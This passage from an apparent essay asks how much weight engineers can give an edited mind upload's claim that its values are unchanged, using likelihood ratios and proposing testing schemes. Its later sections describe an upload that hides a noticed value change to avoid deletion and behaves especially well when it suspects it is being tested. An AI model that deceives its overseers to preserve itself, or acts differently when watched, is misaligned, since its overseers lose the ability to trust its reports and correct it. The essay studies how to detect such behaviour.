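| Valuation and memory | Changed | "No" | No |
| Self-monitoring | Unchanged | "No" | Yes, but she would say it anyway |
| Neither values nor monitoring | Unchanged | "No", unless she expects a change | Usually |

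The first edit weakens only her concern for strangers. She remembers the donations, and she remembers that pictures of starving children used to upset her. If the engineers show her such a picture and ask whether it affects her as it once did, she will probably realise that it doesn't. If they only ask about her values in general, she may say that she is as generous as ever but has done her share by now. Her memory may also become less accurate. Bem and McConnell did nothing directly to their students' memories, but the students still misremembered their old opinion once they had a new one.

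In the second case the engineers also alter her memory, deliberately or by accident. She now recalls that her late husband set up the payments and that she never got round to cancelling them. She will say sincerely that her values haven't changed, and questions about her past won't change her mind, since the recall weight *w* is 1 by design. Bank statements won't prove her wrong, because her altered memory explains the payments. A letter she once wrote to the charity about why she gave would be harder to explain away.

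An edit might damage an upload's self-monitoring without changing her values. If she is then asked whether her values have changed, she will correctly say "no", but her answer isn't good evidence, because she would still describe herself as generous if a later edit made her callous. The damage could also make her feel like a stranger to herself while she goes on choosing exactly as she always did.

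Finally, suppose the engineers only sharpen her hearing. Asked whether her values have changed, she correctly says "no", unless she is so sure that any edit must have changed her that she starts finding differences that aren't there.

All four edits can therefore lead her to say the same word. Engineers who knew which kind of edit they had made would know how much to discount her answer, but they would often be asking her because they weren't sure which kind it was.

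### What is a "no" worth?

A statement is good evidence for something if people are much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. For "no change", the relevant number is

likelihood ratio = chance of saying "no change" if unchanged / chance of saying "no change" if changed

A ratio of 1 means that the statement is worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts slightly against itself.

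Bem and McConnell's counts put this ratio roughly between 0.66 and 1.38 for their students, depending on how five mistaken reports divide between students whose opinion had changed and students whose opinion had not. If the ratio was 0.66, at least a third of the unchanged students must have reported a change. If it was 1.38, more than a quarter of the changed students must have reported some change, whether or not they described it correctly.

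The next step uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a student is as likely to have changed as not, so the odds of no change are 1. The student then says "no change".

Lowest: 1 × 0.66 = 0.66, and 0.66 / (1 + 0.66) = 0.40

Highest: 1 × 1.38 = 1.38, and 1.38 / (1 + 1.38) = 0.58

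The chance that the student's opinion has stayed the same moves from 50 percent to between 40 and 58 percent. A starting chance of 90 percent would move to between 86 and 93 percent. By comparison, if unchanged people were ten times as likely as changed people to say "no change", the statement would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent.

These figures should not be applied to uploads. They come from a few students who spent an hour writing essays on one issue, and five answers are enough to decide whether the statement is evidence for or against its own truth. The students also didn't know that anyone had tried to change their views. For an upload, the ratio could be much higher if the edit left its memory and self-monitoring intact, or exactly 1 if the edit made it say "no" whether or not its values had changed.

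Asking an edited upload the same question repeatedly would not help, because the same memory would produce every answer. If each "no" had a ratio of 1.38 and the answers were independent, ten of them would multiply to about 25 and raise a 50 percent chance to 96 percent, but these answers would not be independent. Asking a thousand copies of the upload would not help either, because the copies share that memory and their identical answers would count as only one piece of evidence.

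When an upload is asked whether its values have changed, a "yes" may be much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose that ten in every 100 changed uploads say that they have changed, and that one in every 100 unchanged uploads mistakenly says so too. "Yes" is then ten times as likely from a changed upload as from an unchanged one, while "no" is only 99 / 90, or 1.1, times as likely from an unchanged upload as from a changed one. Engineers should therefore take such an upload's reports of change seriously, but give little weight to its denials. This depends on false alarms being rare, and they were not rare among the students on the study-skills course.

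### Many small edits

Hanson imagines a stage when a thousand useful mind tweaks are available. Few owners would stop at one, and several small edits can be harder to notice than a single large one.

Suppose an upload rates the importance of honesty out of 100, and its ratings normally vary by about three points from week to week. Each edit lowers the rating by one point. After each edit, the engineers ask whether its values have changed, and the upload compares itself with how it was last time and correctly reports no noticeable difference. After 40 edits, its rating has fallen by 40 points, even though each report was accurate.

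If somebody has kept the first version's answers, comparing each new version's answers with them would reveal a gradual change in values. The upload's memory is a poor substitute, because each edit may have changed it slightly.

Rare accidents also add up. If each edit has a 2 percent chance of changing a value without the upload noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 edits is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If one of those edits damages the upload's self-monitoring, its reports on all later edits would be unreliable. In Shulman's scheme, the best performers become the template for the next generation, so every later copy would inherit the damage.

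### Keeping the edits that draw no complaint

A careful engineer might undo any edit that the upload objects to and try another. This is a sensible precaution when most of the available edits are harmless, but it also ensures that any harmful edit that remains is one the upload can't notice.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 different edits that would each make an upload work faster. Half of them would also change its values, and the upload notices nine in ten of those changes. It objects to those 450 edits and accepts the other 550, of which 50 have changed its values. If the engineer keeps only edits the upload accepts, the chance that a given edit has changed its values falls from 50 to about 9 percent.

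Now suppose that the upload can rarely work faster without giving up something it cares about, so that 990 of the 1,000 edits change its values. It is as observant as before and objects to 891 of them, which leaves 99 harmful edits and ten harmless ones that draw no objection. An engineer who tries edits in random order and stops at the first one that draws no objection has a 91 percent chance of having changed the upload's values. This is true even though the upload notices changes much more reliably than Bem and McConnell's students did, and the engineer rejects every edit it objects to.

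The outcome is worse if the engineer adjusts an edit in response to complaints. Suppose the teacher says that she feels cold towards her daughter. The engineer can restore the warmth or remove the feeling that anything is missing. Either will stop the complaint, and the second may well be easier. An engineer who keeps whichever changes stop the complaints might remove that feeling without intending to deceive anyone.

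After such a search, the upload's final report of "no change" provides no evidence, because the engineer would not have stopped without it. Shulman describes keeping the best performers and deleting the rest, but doesn't consider what happens if performing well includes reassuring their owner. A partial remedy is to keep some questions and tests out of the search and use them only once, on the finished version.

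### Giving the testimony more weight

An edited upload's claim that its values are unchanged would be more believable if engineers had asked it several hundred detailed questions before the edit and stored the answers where it couldn't see them. They should question the upload itself rather than the living person, because Sandberg and Bostrom allow that an emulation may differ from its original through noise alone. They should also ask every question twice before the edit, some weeks apart. Answers vary a little even when nothing has happened in between, and an engineer who didn't know the normal variation might mistake it for the effect of the edit.

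After the edit, the upload would answer the same questions again and separately try to recall its earlier answers. It must not see the old answers first, because people who hear theirs tend to report less change. Suppose it rated the importance of telling a painful truth at 9 before the edit, rates it at 5 now, and recalls having rated it at 6. Then *w* is (6 − 9) / (5 − 9), or 0.75, and its general assurance that nothing has changed deserves little weight. If it had recalled a 9, it would at least have remembered its old view correctly, and its claims about matters nobody asked about would be more credible.

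Only questions on which the upload's answer has changed can test whether it remembers its earlier answers. On the others, it could seem to remember just by giving its current answer, so an engineer who averaged its recall over all the questions could overestimate its memory.

Recorded answers can also match even though an upload's values have changed. If its self-monitoring has failed, it might go on describing its old values, as the dementia patients did. Questions about particular choices would help. The teacher might answer "Do you care about people far away?" from her picture of herself, so it would be better to ask how much she would send to the famine fund this month if her roof were leaking and she had £500 left. It would be better still to give her the £500 and see what she does, since someone with an outdated picture of herself might also predict her own behaviour wrongly.

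Staged situations like those Shulman describes could test choices with much more at stake. But Hanson points out that ems in unusual situations would suspect they were in a simulation, and so would be especially loyal and reliable. A dramatic test might therefore measure how the upload behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Dull, frequent choices would be harder to recognise as tests.

People who knew the upload before the edit could catch changes that the engineers' questions miss. The personalized Turing test could be adapted so that old friends talk to the upload without knowing whether it has been edited. They should write down what the upload is like before the edit, because their memories can drift too. They might also need many conversations. If a changed value shows up in only one conversation in 50, a friend who has ten conversations has an 82 percent chance of missing the change.

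Researchers could also check the upload's values without relying on its testimony, by comparing its choices with those of an unedited copy or by reading its simulated brain directly.

### Mistaken or lying?

The upload might also notice a change and deny it, and it could have strong reasons to. In Shulman's scheme, owners delete failed experiments, so an upload that knows this may expect to be deleted if it reports that it no longer cares about its job. The edit itself can also supply a motive. An upload that has stopped caring about its old friends may see no reason to want to care again, and so may prefer not to tell people who could reverse the change.

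A lying upload and an honestly mistaken one would say the same thing, but only the liar would know the right answer. A reward for accuracy can sometimes bring out what a person knows, as the 25-euro prize seems to have done for some of the vaccinated Germans. If an upload recalled its old answers much better once it was rewarded for accuracy, or once its owner had credibly promised not to delete it, it would have been hiding what it knew. If its recall didn't improve, it might be mistaken, or it might distrust the promise.

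Engineers could also reverse the edit, leave the upload's memories of the edited period intact, and ask what it had noticed. Doctors can do something similar when they turn down a patient's current. If the upload says "I knew, and I was afraid you would delete me", it had been lying. If it is shocked by recordings of itself, it was probably mistaken, although reversing the edit might also have changed how it remembers that period.

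An upload that sincerely wants to keep its values has good reason to help check whether they have changed. Before the edit, it could agree to the tests, choose the questions that matter most to it, and name friends for the engineers to consult. That would be a good sign about the upload before the edit, but a version with different values might cooperate just as willingly afterwards, because it sincerely expects to pass.
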